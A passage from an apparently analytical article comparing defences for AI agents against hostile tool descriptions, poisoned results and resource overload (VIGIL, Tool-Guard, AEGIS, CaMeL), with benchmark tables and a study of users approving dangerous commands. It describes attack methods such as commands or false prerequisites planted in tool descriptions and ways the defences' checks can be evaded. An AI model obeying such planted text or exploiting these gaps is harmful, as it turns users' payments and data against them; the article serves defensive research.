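A guarantee can still be narrow. Progent's doesn't ensure that the initial rules were sensible or that the user will refuse a bad expansion of them. Such guarantees also depend on assumptions, and an attacker who can't break the guarantee can look for a case where an assumption is false. For Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL, the obvious place to look is the list of tools.

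### VIGIL: what happens when the tool list is hostile

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, tested this directly. They wrote 959 attacks that a malicious tool could carry out through its description, its results or its error messages, and compared them with 949 existing attacks in ordinary data such as e-mails. These are the success rates with Alibaba's Qwen3-max:

| | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT | VIGIL |
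|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in ordinary data | 38.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 0.3% |
| Order in a tool description | 88.5% | 44.8% | 62.1% | 16.1% |
| False prerequisite in a description | 71.2% | 20.1% | 28.3% | 1.1% |
| Attractive description | 65.4% | 25.1% | 64.8% | 24.0% |
| All attacks through tools | 73.8% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 79.6% | 46.8% | 76.5% | 74.5% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in ordinary data but followed almost half of the malicious instructions in tool descriptions. Its privileged model never reads a hostile web page, but it has to read the descriptions to identify the available tools. If a description contains a false requirement, the model can write it into the plan, and the interpreter then carries it out like any other step.

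The exact figures for CaMeL may not be fully reliable. They include a 31 percent success rate for attacks that put instructions in the results of malicious tools, which is hard to reconcile with CaMeL's planner never seeing those results.

VIGIL, the researchers' own design, distrusts descriptions and results alike:

1. One model reads only the user's request and sets limits for the task. For a travel booking, these might be that every action concerns travel and that payments go only to businesses.
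2. Another model rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements. It removes orders and false urgency but keeps the account of what the tool does.
3. The agent works out several possible ways to proceed, without carrying any of them out.
4. A verifier, also a language model, checks each one against the limits and judges whether the request requires it. Only a course of action that passes takes effect. Otherwise, the agent tries another.

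The verifier contributed most to security. The success rate of attacks through tools rose from 8.1 to 45.1 percent without it, and to 24.2 percent without the rewriting. Exploring alternatives hardly affected security, but without it the agent completed only 9.1 percent of its tasks while under attack, compared with 27.5 percent for the full system.

Attractive tool descriptions still succeeded 24 percent of the time with Qwen3-max and 38 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The description of a tool that poses as an improved file reader contains no commands and breaks no limits, so there is little for the rewriting or the verifier to catch. VIGIL's effect on harmless tasks also varied by model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reduced the share completed from 65.3 to 40.8 percent.

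VIGIL covers hostile metadata better than CaMeL does, but it doesn't offer the same kind of guarantee, because both its rewriting and its verification depend on models that read the attacker's text or a version of it.

### Isolated planning

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence specifically against poisoned descriptions, focusing on attacks in which one tool's description makes the agent misuse another. For instance, the description of a tool that shows a bank balance might falsely state that a payment is required first. Removing the payment tool would prevent the theft, but that tool is legitimate and the user needs it to pay bills. The poisoned description also stays in the context and influences the agent at every step.

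Their system, Tool-Guard, keeps the two tools apart:

1. All tools start in one list, and a second list, for tools that seem to be under another tool's influence, starts empty.
2. The planner proposes a next call from each list separately. Each time, it may read only the descriptions in that list, and it can answer that no tool fits.
3. Before a call runs, one check asks whether the tool suits the user's request and the steps so far. Another asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results. Language models carry out both.
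4. If either check fails, the call doesn't run. Tool-Guard moves the called tool to the second list, and the planner tries again, up to three attempts in all.

In the bank example, the second check finds that the attacker's account number appears nowhere in the request or the results. Tool-Guard then moves the payment tool to the second list. From then on, the planner doesn't read the balance tool's description when it decides whether to make a payment, and the user can still pay bills.

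The researchers poisoned about 40 percent of AgentDojo's tools, mostly minor ones, and compared Tool-Guard with five other defences on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless tasks completed before | Harmless tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3% | 19.6% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Removing irrelevant tools | 42.3% | 10.3% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
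| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% | 43.3% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% | 24.7% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
| Progent | 32.0% | 19.6% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.3% | 2.1% | 76.3% | 72.2% |

Tool-Guard let through attacks in 2 of the 97 tasks and lowered the agent's success rate on harmless tasks by about four percentage points. DRIFT gave no protection, and Progent made the agent far less useful. The researchers had added text to the poisoned tool descriptions to mislead the models that write DRIFT's and Progent's rules, which is a fair test of systems that treat their tool lists as trustworthy. But they cite Progent under an older title, so they may have tested an earlier version.

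The rates before each defence was applied also range from 20.6 to 43.3 percent, so small differences between rows mean little. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, an agent using Tool-Guard needed about 45 percent more tokens than an undefended agent and took nearly four times as long.

The checks stopped most attacks, even though the method is named for isolation. When the researchers kept the checks and removed the separate lists, the attack success rate stayed at 2.1 percent, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 55.7 percent. Isolation therefore mainly lets the agent keep working after a check has failed. The researchers' published instructions for the planner include both lists and tell it to choose from only one. If the experiments used this version, the planner could always read the poisoned descriptions.

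The checks may be weaker than the results suggest. Their instructions mention account numbers and addresses with "attacker-like patterns", and the account in the published example attack begins with "EVIL". A real attacker would choose something less obvious. The first check also reads the description of the tool it is judging, although Shi, Wang and colleagues write that poisoned descriptions don't reach the checks. An attacker could use that description to argue for the tool's approval.

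With the defence in place, at most 2.1 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded, including those from an automated method that kept rewording the description. But the tests used GPT-4o-mini, which resisted about 85 percent of even the strongest of these attacks without any defence.

The second check can miss attacks in hostile results because it accepts any recipient that appears in an earlier result. If a museum's web page contains the attacker's address, the check treats that address as coming from a known source. Tool-Guard is designed for poisoned descriptions, and it would need to be combined with a defense such as CaMeL to handle poisoned pages.

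### AEGIS: limits on resources

An agent can also do damage with a single request that overloads a server, such as one for a thousand images. Priya and colleagues designed AEGIS to stop such requests, which may come from a misled agent or from a user who didn't consider the load on the server. The researchers examined 937 tools from 56 MCP servers and found that 441 had at least one parameter that could cause this kind of overload.

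Servers use different names for the same parameter, which makes it harder for an administrator to set limits across them. The maximum number of results is called `limit` on one server, `maxResults` on another and `count` on a third. AEGIS uses a language model to read each tool's definition in advance and translate such parameters into a common vocabulary, so one type of rule can cover many servers. It then tests each server under load to find the highest safe value. A gateway between the agents and the servers enforces the limits.

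In the main test, 200 users each asked an image server for 1,000 pictures at the same time. Four of the 200 requests succeeded without AEGIS, and all 200 succeeded with it. The server kept running with AEGIS, which had set the limit at 10 pictures. The researchers write that AEGIS rejects requests over the limit, so it is unclear whether the "successful" requests returned any pictures or only a quick refusal.

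AEGIS doesn't protect against data theft, since an address book fits easily into a small request. Its translation also relies on the publisher's own definition of each tool, so a misleading definition could hide a costly parameter. The model's translations matched the researchers' own only about 83 percent of the time. Calls to tools that AEGIS hasn't analysed go unchecked.

### What people approve, and how often

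Most of these designs ask the user to decide when the software can't. Progent asks about expansions of the agent's permissions, and DRIFT asks about risky departures from the plan. Meta's rule calls for user oversight of any agent with all three properties. This works only if the user can see what is wrong and is still paying attention.

The first condition often fails, as it did with the approval windows in the Invariant Labs demonstrations. Even a complete window can't show what a tool's code does with a correct call.

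The second condition fails more often than many developers might expect. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code. In each session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which software decides instead of the user, would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

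Programmers approve dozens of harmless commands a day, so by the time a harmful one appears, clicking yes has become a habit. To reduce the number of approval requests, Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading public data would need no approval, changes to the user's own files would need a quick confirmation, and payments or outgoing emails would need a stricter one. Progent's solver also limits requests, since only 6 percent of rule changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions that needed approval.

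Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test automatic mode against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they could have missed a weakness that affects a few percent of situations. Willison accepts that the mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation and would still rather not give agents access to dangerous tools and data.

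People can review well under better conditions. Human review of Progent's rules stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests, probably because a short list of permissions is easier to judge than a command that interrupts other work. For the museum e-mail, a useful approval request would show the full message and the recipient's address, both taken from the tool call rather than the model's summary. It would also warn the user if the address didn't match the one saved for Ana.
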